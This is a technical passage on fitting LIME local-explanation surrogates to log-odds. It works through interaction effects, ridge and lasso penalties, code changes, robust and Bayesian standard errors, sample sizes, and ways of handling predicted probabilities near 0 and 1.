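| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.889 | −0.889 | 0.731 | 0.869 |

The surrogate predicts 4.222 at x, where the black box returns 4. Least squares doesn't force the surrogate through x, even though x has the largest weight. The weighted R², the usual summary of the fit, is

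R² = 1 − Σ π(z)[ℓ(z) − fit]² / Σ π(z)[ℓ(z) − weighted mean of ℓ]²

Here it is 1 − 0.444/2.056 ≈ 0.78. The remaining 22% of the weighted variation comes entirely from the interaction, which a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce.

The two repairs make a large difference even in this small example:

| Fit | φ0 | φ1 | φ2 | Fitted ℓ at x | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, with intercept | 1.889 | 1.667 | 0.667 | 4.222 | 0.78 |
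| Unweighted, with intercept | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.73 |
| Weighted, no intercept | 0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 0.003 |

The surrogate without an intercept has a weighted R² of almost zero, so it fits about as well as always predicting the average log-odds. Its prediction must be zero when both features are zero, so fitting the high log-odds near x inflates both coefficients.

Even in the best of these fits, the coefficient of feature 2 is easy to misread. It is 0.667, although removing only feature 2 from x doesn't change the log-odds, which are 4 at both (1, 1) and (1, 0). Each slope is again an average of the feature's effects with the other feature present and absent, now weighted 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. For feature 1, these effects are 1 and 3, which average to 1.667. For feature 2, they are 0 and 2, which average to 0.667.

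A narrower kernel brings the second coefficient closer to zero. If each missing feature multiplies the weight by w, then φ2 = 2w/(1 + w), which is 0.667 at w = 0.5 and 0.18 at w = 0.1. Because the coefficient of an interacting feature depends on the neighbourhood, it has no single correct value.

That neighbourhood depends on how the explainer samples copies as well as on the kernel. An explainer that samples at random will draw some combinations more often than others, and the effective weight of a combination is its proximity weight times the number of draws. Suppose the two features were columns of a table and LIME used its default settings. In a given column, a copy falls outside x's range three times as often as inside it, and the kernel multiplies the weight of a copy outside the range by 0.64. The effective w is therefore 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so distant copies outweigh near ones. The slopes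 become 2.32 and 1.32, and the surrogate predicts log-odds of 4.87 at x instead of 4.

Text has a similar problem. In the LIME package's source code, which uithub reproduces, every random draw for a text deletes at least one word, so only one of the 5,000 rows is the original text. Its large proximity weight can't compensate for its being a single row.

### What ridge and lasso penalties do

Ridge penalizes the squares of the coefficients. The lasso instead penalizes their absolute values, with the term α(|φ1| + … + |φd|). When features are strongly correlated, ridge tends to spread the effect across them, while the lasso often keeps one and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero.

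The example shows the difference clearly, because its two features are uncorrelated under the weights. Write S for a feature's weighted sum of squares around its weighted mean, which is 0.5 for both. Leaving the intercept free, each penalty acts on one slope at a time:

ridge slope = least-squares slope × S/(S + λ)

lasso slope = least-squares slope moved towards zero by α/(2S), stopping at zero

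With λ = 1, ridge cuts both slopes to a third of their size. The shrinkage is this severe only because there are four copies. With a thousand copies of each combination, S is 500 and the slopes lose 0.2%. The penalty's effect therefore depends on how many copies the explainer draws and how much weight they have. Narrowing the kernel to get a more local explanation lowers S, which increases the shrinkage unless the analyst also lowers λ.

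Penalising the intercept as well can increase a feature's coefficient, even though the penalty is meant to shrink coefficients. With λ = 1 on all three coefficients, the fit is φ0 = 1.436, φ1 = 1.194 and φ2 = 0.861. The coefficient of feature 2 has risen from 0.667 because the intercept is now too low and the feature coefficients compensate for it.

A penalty chosen for probabilities may not suit log-odds, depending on the type of penalty. The table below shows the same penalties applied to both kinds of target, with the same four copies and weights and a free intercept.

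| Penalty | φ1, log-odds | φ2, log-odds | φ1, probability | φ2, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.667 | 0.667 | 0.103 | 0.074 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Lasso, α = 0.08 | 1.587 | 0.587 | 0.023 | 0 |

Ridge reduces every slope to a third on both scales. The reduction is the same because the matrix to the left of ℓ in the closed form doesn't depend on the target, so multiplying the target by ten multiplies the coefficients by ten, with or without the penalty. The larger size of log-odds coefficients is therefore not in itself a reason to change λ. A λ chosen by cross-validation (testing several values on copies left out of the fit) may still differ between the two scales, because a black box can be closer to linear on one than on the other.

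The lasso subtracts a fixed amount from each slope, so its effect depends on the target's unit. An α of 0.08 removes feature 2 and most of feature 1 from the probability fit. In the log-odds fit, the same α reduces the first slope by only 5% and the second by 12%. An analyst who switches from probabilities to log-odds and keeps α will usually get a longer list of features. Multiplying α by c would correct for this if the log-odds were just the probabilities multiplied by c, but the slopes grow by a factor of 16 for feature 1 and 9 for feature 2, so α has to be chosen again.

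LIME users can mostly avoid this problem because they set K, the number of features to keep. If they choose the lasso for feature selection, the software increases the penalty until at most K features remain. Changing the unit of the target doesn't affect that limit. The selected features can still differ between p and ℓ, since the two scales can rank the features differently.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how the program scales its loss. According to its change log, *lime 0.5.4*, the R version of the package, changed λ to match the Python version.

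### Making the change in LIME

Nanavati and Prasad say that L-CLIMAX needs only a slight change to LIME. This is true of the loss, because the user can pass LIME a function that returns log-odds. This change doesn't reproduce their class balancing, but weighted least squares doesn't require balanced classes. In the interaction example, the regression has a unique solution even though all four copies have a probability above 0.7.

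Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, had already fitted LIME to log-odds instead of probabilities. They did this to put LIME's coefficients on the same scale as the true coefficients of models whose log-odds are a known sum over the features, so that they could compare the two.

For tabular data, the simplest route is LIME's regression mode, which accepts one unrestricted number per row:

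```python
def log_odds(rows):
    p = model.predict_proba(rows)[:, 1]
    return np.log(p / (1 - p))

explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(training_data, mode="regression")
explanation = explainer.explain_instance(x, log_odds)
```

The index 1 selects the second class. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would make the target infinite and stop the regression, so a working version must guard against those values.

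Classification mode also works if the function returns a table with one column per class. In Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the tabular module, a plain list of numbers raises an error. For a table, the code only checks whether each row adds up to 1, and if not, it prints a warning and continues. A user who is passing log-odds on purpose can ignore the warning's advice to check that the classifier doesn't return log probabilities.

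The text and image explainers have no regression mode, but they don't check whether the outputs are probabilities. With two classes, the function can return −ℓ in the first column and ℓ in the second:

```python
def log_odds_columns(texts):
    l = log_odds(texts)
    return np.column_stack([-l, l])
```

With more classes, column k can hold the one-versus-rest log-odds of class k. For a pairwise fit, a single column of ln(p_a/p_b) is enough, but it must be a one-column table, not a list. A comment in Lightrun's *Getting LIME does not currently support classifier models without scores for LinearSVC*, a repost of a discussion among LIME users, makes the same point about the shape and adds that the values need not be probabilities. Another user still got an error until he set `labels=(0,)`, because LIME explains column 1 by default and a one-column table has only column 0.

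The package draws a bar chart of class probabilities beside the explanation. With these functions, the chart would show log-odds as if they were probabilities. Setting `predict_proba=False` in the display command removes the chart.

The newest release in the LIME package's release list is version 0.2.0.1, from 26 June 2020. The LIME documentation and the source code give these defaults:

| Setting | Text | Tables | Images |
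|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Features kept | up to 10 | up to 10 | up to 100,000, in practice all |
| Distance | cosine, times 100 | Euclidean | cosine |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 |
| Final regression | ridge, λ = 1, free intercept | the same | the same |

The text width of 25 is the same as 0.25 on an ordinary cosine distance, because the code multiplies the distance by 100. All three explainers run the final regression with scikit-learn's *Ridge*, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, where λ is the `alpha` parameter. With thousands of copies and the default kernels, λ = 1 usually has little effect. With few copies or a narrow kernel, it's safer to pass a regression with a smaller penalty, such as `model_regressor=Ridge(alpha=0.01)`. Passing `Ridge(fit_intercept=False)` would repeat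 L-CLIMAX's omission of the intercept.

Feature selection runs before the final regression and has its own settings. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the software adds them one at a time, choosing the feature that most raises the weighted R² of an unpenalized regression. If the user asks for more, it fits a ridge regression with λ = 0.01 to all the features and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value at x. Changing `model_regressor` affects neither method. To fit every feature, the user must set `feature_selection='none'`.

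A logistic regression is a good test of the new function because its log-odds are exactly linear. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that tabular LIME with its default settings recovers the important coefficients of a linear model and ignores columns that the model doesn't use. Their result covers a logistic regression only if LIME is fitted to the regression's log-odds, because the probabilities aren't linear in the inputs.

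By default, LIME's coefficients describe quartile ranges, so an exact comparison with the logistic regression's coefficients requires `discretize_continuous=False` and `feature_selection='none'`. LIME then standardises each column, so its coefficient should equal the logistic regression's coefficient times the column's standard deviation, apart from slight ridge shrinkage. The weighted R² should be very close to 1. A clearly lower value suggests that the prediction function is still returning probabilities rather than log-odds.

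For text, the same test works with a logistic regression on plain word counts, because deleting a word changes the log-odds by its coefficient times the number of times it occurs, regardless of which other words have been deleted. The test doesn't work if the classifier rescales its features to a fixed total length, as many text classifiers do, because deleting one word then changes the values of all the others.

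## Interpreting the noise term and putting error bars on the coefficients

Most classifiers return the same probability every time they receive the same input, so for them ε(z) is a fixed function of z that reflects the linear model's lack of fit. Nanavati and Prasad instead treat it as normally distributed noise.

For the interaction example, we can write this function down. Each feature's weighted mean is 2/3, and centring both features there splits the interaction term into a product and a linear part:

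−2z1z2 = −2(z1 − 2/3)(z2 − 2/3) − (4/3)z1 − (4/3)z2 + 8/9

The surrogate absorbs the linear part, which is why its slopes are 3 − 4/3 = 1.667 and 2 − 4/3 = 0.667. The residual is what remains:

ε(z) = −2(z1 − 2/3)(z2 − 2/3)

This formula reproduces the four residuals from the previous section, and repeating the queries would give the same numbers again.

These residuals are easy to overlook because, for any black box, least squares makes their weighted average zero over all the copies, over the copies that keep feature 1, and over the copies that lack it. A plot of the residuals against one on/off feature therefore shows no trend in their average. An analyst can see the misfit only by looking at combinations of features.

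### Where randomness enters

An explainer usually draws its copies at random, and when the surrogate doesn't fit, the coefficients depend on the draw. Suppose it draws 20 copies in the interaction example, with all four combinations equally likely. One draw might contain 7 copies with (1, 1), 4 with (1, 0), 6 with (0, 1) and 3 with (0, 0), which gives feature 1 a coefficient of 1.41. Another might contain 4, 6, 4 and 6 copies, in the same order, which gives 1.86. The coefficients differ only because the counts do, since the classifier returned the same log-odds for each combination in both draws.

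Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, call this a "conspiracy" of nonlinearity and random regressors (the inputs to a regression, here the interpretable features). Both are needed for the coefficients to vary between draws. If the log-odds were exactly linear, any draw that separates the features would give the same coefficients. Fixing the software's random seed makes the explanation repeatable but only hides the variation, because another seed would give different coefficients.

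Some black boxes add noise of their own. A neural network that switches off random units during prediction can return 0.91 and then 0.88 for the same input. The residual then has two parts, which Buja and colleagues call the nonlinearity and the noise. The simplest way to separate them is to query the model twenty times with the same input. If all the answers are the same, the noise is zero at that input.

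Probabilities estimated from votes are noisy if the black box takes a new vote for each query. With m independent yes-or-no votes, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

1/√(m·p(1 − p))

With 100 votes, the standard deviation of the noise in the log-odds is about 0.20 at p = 0.5 and 0.33 at p = 0.9. The noise level therefore varies between copies even when they all receive the same number of votes. The noise also biases the log-odds slightly (by about 0.04 at p = 0.9), and drawing more copies doesn't remove this bias. By contrast, a trained random forest uses the same trees for every query, so its vote shares have no noise.

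Rounding isn't random either. A service that reports two decimals returns 0.98 for any probability between 0.975 and 0.985, which covers log-odds from 3.66 to 4.18. The rounding error is the same each time you query the same input, so it acts as additional lack of fit.

In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) list much the same sources of uncertainty: a finite number of copies, random sampling, the surrogate's approximation error, and noise in the predictions. If we run a deterministic classifier on every possible copy, only the approximation error remains.

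### What least squares estimates when the model is wrong

If no linear function matches the log-odds, there are no "true" coefficients for the fit to recover. The fit still has a definite target, which is the best weighted linear approximation:

φ* minimises E{π(z) · [ℓ(z) − φ0 − φ·z]²}

E is the average over every copy the explainer could draw, and φ* here includes the intercept. As the number of copies grows, the unpenalized estimates approach φ*. Halbert White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980) studies this kind of approximation.

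Buja and colleagues show that the best linear approximation depends on the distribution of the regressors if and only if the true function is nonlinear. This is why the slopes in the interaction example changed with the kernel width and the sampling.

The same authors suggest an interpretation of slopes that doesn't require the true relationship to be linear. For each pair of copies, we can divide the difference in output by the difference in the feature, after adjusting both for the other features. The slope is a weighted average of these ratios, with more weight on pairs that differ more in the feature. This is less convenient than "the effect of the feature with everything else held constant", but it remains true when the features interact.

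The statistician David Freedman doubted that error bars on such estimates are useful. Buja and colleagues quote him as seeing no clear reason for applied workers to care about the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter. His objection is weaker here than in most applied work, because an analyst who fits a local surrogate intends it as an approximation. However, an error bar for φ* measures only how accurately the explainer has estimated the best linear fit, not how well that fit matches the classifier.

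### Classical and robust standard errors

A coefficient's standard error is the standard deviation it would have over repeated draws of copies. With a row of ones added to Z and no penalty, the classical formula takes the variances from the diagonal of

σ̂²(ZΠZᵀ)⁻¹, with σ̂² = Σ π(z_i)r_i²/(n − d − 1)

This assumes that each residual is independent noise with variance σ²/π(z_i), as the proximity weights imply. The robust alternative makes no such assumption and uses the squared residuals themselves:

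(ZΠZᵀ)⁻¹ · [Σ π(z_i)² r_i² z_i z_iᵀ] · (ZΠZᵀ)⁻¹

Here z_i is column i of Z. Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator, because the two outer matrices enclose the term in square brackets. It is best known as a remedy for heteroscedasticity, where the noise variance differs between points. Buja and colleagues point out that White's paper on unknown functions proved a stronger result, that in large samples with random regressors the formula remains correct even if the true function is nonlinear and there is no noise. This is the situation of an explainer with a deterministic classifier.

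For a single coefficient, the sandwich standard error simplifies to

SE(φ_j) = √(Σ π(z_i)² r_i² a_i²) / Σ π(z_i)a_i²

where a_i is feature j after removing whatever a weighted regression on the other features predicts. In the interaction example, a_i for feature 1 is simply z1 − 2/3. The table compares the two formulas with the actual variation in that coefficient for three ways of choosing a large number n of copies.

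| Choice of copies | Classical SE | Sandwich SE | Actual SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all combinations equally likely, then weighted | 0.943/√n | 0.937/√n | 0.937/√n |
| Random, in proportion to the weights, then unweighted | 0.943/√n | 1.155/√n | 1.155/√n |
| Each combination exactly n/4 times, then weighted | 0.943/√n | 0.937/√n | 0 |

All three choices have the same target, 1.667. The classical formula is almost right in the first row, but only by coincidence. In the second row it gives a standard error that is 18% too small, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the target only about 89% of the time. This row matters in practice because, according to Chugh and colleagues, the LIME variant *GLIME* (2023) samples directly from a distribution concentrated near the input.

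In the third row nothing is random, so both formulas give nonzero standard errors when there is no uncertainty. If the explainer queries each combination once, the classical formula gives a coefficient of 1.667 with a standard error of 0.943, although no other value is possible. An analyst who can query every combination of features therefore needs no error bars. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) states the general result that, when the model is misspecified, robust standard errors are consistent for random regressors but only conservative (on average too large) for fixed ones.

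The two formulas can differ much more on real data. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six characteristics of each tract. The sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the classical one for the share of industrial property and 0.58 times the classical one for median income. In theory, the ratio can take any positive value.

Python's statsmodels package computes sandwich standard errors for weighted regressions:

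```python
import statsmodels.api as sm

fit = sm.WLS(l, sm.add_constant(Z), weights=w).fit(cov_type="HC1")
print(fit.params, fit.bse)
```

In this code, `Z` has one row per copy, `l` holds the log-odds and `w` the proximity weights. The option `HC1` adds a small correction for the number of coefficients. LIME's explanation object doesn't contain the copies, but LIME passes them to the regression supplied as `model_regressor`, so a user can recover them by supplying a version of *Ridge* that saves its inputs.

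The bootstrap is another way to estimate the standard errors, and it needs no formula. It repeatedly draws n rows with replacement from the stored copies, keeping each row's log-odds and weight, and refits the linear model. The standard deviation of each coefficient across the refits is its standard error. Because the log-odds are already stored, this takes no new queries to the classifier. In the Los Angeles data, bootstrap and sandwich standard errors differed by less than 6%. The bootstrap also works with a ridge penalty, although the intervals are then for the penalized coefficients.

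Both methods need enough copies to be reliable, and Buja and colleagues warn that the sandwich is very sensitive to outliers. Another problem arises when an explainer selects the top features and then fits them to the same copies, because the standard errors are calculated as if the features had been chosen in advance. The bootstrap can account for the selection if it repeats that step in every resample.

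### BayesLIME

BayesLIME puts an interval around each of LIME's coefficients. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, designed it for probabilities, but its equations accept log-odds just as well. The model is

y = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

They model ε as noise but describe it as the mismatch between the explanation and the black box, which is lack of fit.

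A Bayesian analysis also needs prior distributions, which describe beliefs about the unknowns before any queries. BayesLIME gives the coefficients a normal prior with a mean of zero and variance σ², and gives σ² a prior so weak that it has almost no influence. After the queries, and for a given σ², the coefficients follow a normal distribution with

mean φ̂ = VZΠy and covariance σ²V, where V = (ZΠZᵀ + I)⁻¹

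The posterior mean is the ridge solution with λ = 1. If the model and priors are right, each coefficient has a 95% probability of lying in its 95% credible interval, which is roughly φ̂_j ± 1.96s√V_jj. Here s², the estimate of the error variance, is the weighted sum of squared residuals plus the sum of squared coefficients, all divided by the number of copies.

With many copies, this is almost the classical standard error. Like classical intervals, BayesLIME's intervals therefore have the right width only if the lack of fit behaves like independent noise with variance σ²/π(z). The equations also omit the intercept, so an analyst should add one before using them on log-odds.

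Slack and colleagues use the same model to estimate how many copies an explanation needs. The explainer starts with S copies and computes s² and the average proximity weight π̄. The number of additional copies is then

G = 4s² / (π̄ · [W/1.96]²) − S

for a 95% interval. They call W the width of the interval, but in their derivation W/1.96 is the standard error, so W is actually half the width.

If we ignore the prior, the interaction example with equally likely combinations has s² = 0.111 and π̄ = 0.5625. An interval of ±0.1 then needs about 304 copies in total, and ±0.05 needs four times as many. The sandwich formula gives 337 for ±0.1. The rule gives a slightly low number here because it assumes that each feature is present half the time after weighting, when the true share is two thirds. On pictures of the handwritten digit 4, after 200 initial copies, the estimated number of copies ranged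 from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and up to 20,000 for stricter ones. The intervals were close to the requested widths. For log-odds, W must be in log-odds units, so a value chosen for probabilities no longer makes sense.

To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 copies and counted how often they contained the "true" coefficients.

| Data | Black box | Coverage of 95% intervals |
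|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | random forest | 95.5% |
| German Credit (loan applications) | random forest | 96.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits, seven classes tested) | small neural network | 95.2–97.2% |
| ImageNet (photographs, four classes tested) | VGG16 network | 91.4–94.8% |

These figures suggest that the classical error model often works well enough for LIME's sampling. But the coefficients treated as true came from the same linear fit with 10,000 copies, so the test shows that 100 copies can predict what 10,000 would give. A surrogate that fits the classifier badly would do equally well if it always settled on the same coefficients. The choice of prior can also matter. In one test, a strong prior that the error is tiny reduced coverage to 72.2%.

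BayesLIME has a separate score for fit, P(ε = 0), which is the estimated density of the error at zero and, despite the notation, not a probability. With many copies, the score is about 0.4/s, or 1.2 in the interaction example, so it contains the same information as the size of the residuals. Its value depends on the unit, so scores for log-odds and probabilities aren't comparable.

### BayLIME's priors and S-LIME's stopping rule

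Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use the prior to bring in outside knowledge. With one feature, standardised to have variance 1, and a constant proximity weight w, their estimate is

[λ/(λ + αwn)] × prior mean + [αwn/(λ + αwn)] × least-squares estimate

Here λ is the strength of the prior and α is one over the error variance. If λ = 200 and αwn = 100, the prior gets two thirds of the weight in the estimate. Zhao and colleagues took priors from explanations of similar inputs, from Grad-CAM heatmaps, and from a tool that detects hidden triggers in networks.

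A good prior reduces the variation between runs because it doesn't depend on which copies are drawn, but a bad one can make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad", as they acknowledge. The error model creates another problem when the classifier is deterministic. If the analyst fixes λ and estimates α from the data, a poor linear fit lowers α and so gives the prior more influence. The classifier's exact outputs then count for less because the surrogate is too simple. When the surrogate models log-odds, the prior mean must also be in log-odds units, which a heatmap doesn't provide.

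*s-LIME* needs no prior and decides only when to stop sampling. As the lasso adds features one at a time, the algorithm compares the two candidates most correlated with the current residuals. It then tests whether the leading candidate would still lead in a new draw of the same size. If the test gives a p-value p above the chosen level α (a significance level here), the algorithm increases the number of copies to

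n′ = n · (Z_α/Z_p)²

where Z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and p = 0.2, it draws 3,820 copies and starts again. Two equally important features could keep it running forever, so the user sets a maximum.

The test estimates its variances from the observed products of residuals and features, much as the sandwich formula does, so it doesn't require ε to be noise with a known variance. But it only stabilises the order in which features enter the model, so a coefficient can still be imprecise after the algorithm stops.

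### How many copies are enough

General theory gives little practical help in choosing the number of copies. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that the coefficients settle around a fixed limit, but the number of copies it requires to guarantee this grows with the seventh power of the number of image regions and with e^(4/h²). At the default width of h = 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. *GLIME* gives a bound for LIME that grows exponentially with the number of features. Both results cover the worst case, so LIME may need fewer copies for an ordinary classifier.

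*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With LIME's default of 5,000 perturbed copies per report, the explanations changed between runs. About 50,000 copies seemed to be the minimum for repeatable explanations, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes.

Choosing copies more carefully can reduce the number needed. *Green LIME* (2025) applies the statistical design of experiments, partly to save energy. EAGLE, a method by Chugh and colleagues, repeatedly picks the copies with the largest π(z)·zᵀVz, where the surrogate's weighted uncertainty is highest. Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of copies EAGLE needs grows only linearly with the number of features, but they assume that the black box is linear apart from normal noise.

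Without that assumption, choosing the copies can also change the target. Suppose a design for the interaction example queries only x and the two copies that each lack one feature. The fit is then 3 + z1, with a coefficient of 0 for feature 2 instead of 0.667. Its residuals and standard errors are zero, yet it misses the log-odds of the fourth combination by 2. Slack and colleagues looked for this bias in their adaptive sampler, which favours copies with uncertain predictions. On ImageNet photographs, its coefficients came very close to those from 10,000 random copies, so the shift can be small in practice.

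### More queries don't improve the fit

In the interaction example with equally likely combinations, the coefficient of feature 2 has the same standard error as that of feature 1. The table shows how its 95% interval shrinks.

| Copies | Coefficient of feature 2 | Typical residual | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.667 ± 0.184 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.667 ± 0.058 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.667 ± 0.026 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
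| 1,000,000 | 0.667 ± 0.002 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

(The table centres each interval on the target and gives the long-run values of the last two columns. The typical residual is the square root of the weighted mean squared residual.)

The coefficient of 0.667 averages two effects, 0 and 2, and every interval in the table excludes both. The intervals are correct for the average, but a narrow one makes it easier to mistake that average for the effect of removing feature 2 from this input.

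Slack and colleagues prove more generally that, in BayesLIME, the uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero as the number of copies grows, while the variance of the error term approaches the squared bias of the linear model. The same applies to every interval in this section when the black box is deterministic.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different kind of error. On four benchmarks, LIME with 100,000 copies had a higher error than the paper's own methods with 100. The paper attributes the gap to a constraint that its explanations satisfy and LIME's don't, a difference that more data can't fix. The error measure favours methods that satisfy the constraint, so the result doesn't show how LIME's fit compares in general.

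An analyst should therefore report the typical residual next to the interval, in the same unit. More copies will narrow a wide interval. If the interval is already narrow but the residual is large, the surrogate has to change, for example by gaining a feature for the interaction. With z1z2 included, the surrogate in the example reproduces all four log-odds exactly, so the residuals and standard errors are zero.

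## Handling predicted probabilities close to 0 and 1

A linear model can't be fitted to the log-odds if even one copy has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because its log-odds are then minus or plus infinity. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 have finite log-odds, but these can be so large in magnitude that a few copies dominate the fit.

### Where zeros and ones come from

Random forests routinely produce probabilities at or near 0 and 1. Mueller (2017) explained to scikit-learn users, in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point*, that each leaf of an unregularized tree gives one class a probability of 100%. The forest averages its trees, so 10 such trees can only return multiples of 0.1, and 100 trees can only return multiples of 0.01. When all the trees agree, the forest's prediction is exactly 0 or 1. Nanavati and Prasad used scikit-learn's random forests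 as the black box for all four of their tabular datasets, but their formula for L-CLIMAX includes no step for handling these values.

In exact arithmetic, a softmax never outputs 0 or 1, but rounding can produce either value. With two classes, if class a's score exceeds class b's by t, then p_a = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The denominator rounds to 1 once t passes about 16.6 in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, or about 36.7 in double precision. Floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1, so at t = 20 a single-precision network returns p_a = 1 but p_b = 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. Computing ln(p_a/(1 − p_a)) then gives infinity, while ln(p_a/p_b) gives the correct value of 20. With more classes, adding up the other classes' probabilities is likewise safer than subtracting p_a from 1.

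That trick can't restore digits that a service has rounded off. A service that reports two decimals returns 1.00 for every probability of 0.995 or more, so the log-odds could be anything above 5.29. Some services return only the predicted label, which amounts to a probability of 0 or 1 for every copy.

### One feature and an arbitrary constant

Suppose the surrogate has a single on/off feature and all copies have equal weight. When the feature is on, the black box returns 0.9. When it is off, the black box returns 0.5 for half the copies and 0 for the other half, because of something else in the input that the surrogate leaves out.

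The usual fix for infinite log-odds is clipping, which raises any probability below a small constant c to c and lowers any above 1 − c to 1 − c. The fitted coefficients can then depend heavily on c. With one on/off feature, the least-squares coefficient is the mean log-odds with the feature minus the mean log-odds without it. Suppose the predicted probability is always 0.9 with the feature, and is 0 in half the samples and 0.5 in the other half without it. The mean log-odds with the feature is ln 9 = 2.197. With c = 10⁻³, the zeros have log-odds of −6.907 after clipping, so the mean without the feature is −3.453 and the coefficient is 5.65. With c = 10⁻⁶, the zeros have log-odds of −13.816 and the coefficient is 9.10.

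The classifier is the same in both fits. Each further tenfold reduction in c adds another 1.15 to the coefficient, which reaches 19.5 at c = 10⁻¹⁵.

A logistic regression fitted to the probabilities as soft labels instead averages the probabilities before taking the log-odds. The average without the feature is 0.25, whose log-odds are −1.099. The log-odds with the feature are 2.197, so the coefficient is 2.197 + 1.099 = 3.30. Clipping at 10⁻⁶ doesn't change this figure, and clipping at 10⁻³ changes it only to 3.29.

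None of these coefficients describes what happens when the feature is removed. In half the cases the log-odds fall by 2.2, and in the other half the predicted probability of the class falls to effectively 0. The best fix is to find the missing feature that separates the two groups. Until then, the analyst's choice of loss determines how the coefficient averages the two effects.

### Clipping and count corrections

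Software packages use different default constants. The R function described in RDocumentation's *empLogit* adds 10⁻³ to both p and 1 − p by default. Fox's R function, described in *logit transformation of proportion or percent*, makes a much larger adjustment. If any value is exactly 0 or 1, it rescales all the values to the range from 0.025 to 0.975. One zero therefore changes the log-odds of every other copy except those at 0.5, and the log-odds for a probability of 0.9 fall from 2.197 to 1.992. On the example, the two defaults give coefficients of 5.64 and 3.82.

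When the probability is a share of votes, there is a more principled constant. If k of n votes favour the class, the corrected log-odds are

ln((k + ½) / (n − k + ½))

With 100 votes and none in favour, this is ln(0.5/100.5) = −5.30.

The reason for choosing a half is bias. Suppose the votes are independent and each favours the class with probability p. If we add a constant a to both counts and expand the logarithms around their expected values, the average error of the log-odds is approximately

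(a − ½)(1 − 2p) / (n·p(1 − p))

This is zero when a = ½. With a = 0, n = 100 and p = 0.9, it is 0.04, which is the small bias that more copies can't remove. *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios, d' and the empirical logit transform*, a page on the statistics wiki of the MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, cites the same result for the log of an odds ratio. The coefficient of a single on/off feature is the log of an odds ratio.

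The expansion is poor when the expected count is close to zero, where a correction matters most. Statisticians have also used other constants. The blog Publishable Stuff (2013) describes John Tukey's habit of adding 1/6, which would give 0 votes out of 100 a log-odds of −6.40. *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit* (Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas, 1985) compared adding ½ with subtracting ½, which David Cox had suggested for weighted regressions, and found that neither reduced the bias in every case.

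The argument about bias doesn't apply directly to a trained forest, because its vote shares have no noise. Adding half a vote is still a sensible way to keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1, by an amount matched to the resolution of the output. An analyst could also treat the 100 trees as a sample from all the trees that the training procedure might have grown. Adding half a vote would then have its usual justification, but the explanation would describe that larger, hypothetical forest.

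The analyst can check any choice of constant by refitting the linear model to the stored probabilities with a constant ten times smaller, which requires no new queries to the classifier. If the coefficients change noticeably, they depend on the constant as well as on the classifier.

### Weighting by p(1 − p)

Another approach keeps the log-odds but gives less weight to the extreme ones. The weight comes from the sampling error of an estimated probability. If a share p̂ of n independent votes favours the class, its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The slope of ℓ with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)), and a small error in p̂ is multiplied by this slope when it passes into the log-odds. The variance is therefore multiplied by the slope squared:

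Var(ℓ̂) ≈ [1/(p(1 − p))]² · p(1 − p)/n = 1/(n·p(1 − p))

Least squares works best when each point's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so the weight should be n·p(1 − p).

This weighting is much older than local explanation. Joseph Berkson, chief statistician at the Mayo Clinic, worked on bioassay, in which researchers give groups of animals different doses of a drug and count the deaths. In *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay* (Berkson, 1944), he transformed the death rates so that the logistic curve became a straight line, then fitted the line by weighted least squares. According to *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003), Berkson also coined the word "logit" in the 1944 paper, by analogy with the older "probit", and his colleagues derided the word at first.

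Statisticians call Berkson's method minimum logit chi-square, because it approximates the fit that minimises Pearson's chi-square statistic,

χ² = Σ n(p − P)² / (P(1 − P))

where p is the observed rate at a dose and P the fitted one. Armitage and Allen, in *Methods of Estimating the LD50 in Quantal Response Data*, give the derivation. The difference p − P equals the difference in log-odds multiplied by the slope P′(1 − P′) at some point P′ between the two rates. They approximate the square of that slope by p(1 − p)·P(1 − P). The factor P(1 − P) then cancels, which leaves

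χ² ≈ Σ n·p(1 − p) · [ℓ(p) − ℓ(P)]²

The weights now depend only on the observed rates, so a single weighted regression gives the estimates. This mattered a great deal when people did the calculations by hand. Cramer notes that computers later removed this advantage and that maximum likelihood became the norm.

An explainer can use the method with the interpretable features in place of the doses and the black box's probabilities in place of the death rates. It also multiplies p(1 − p) by the proximity weight π(z). If every probability comes from the same number of votes, n is constant and can be left out.

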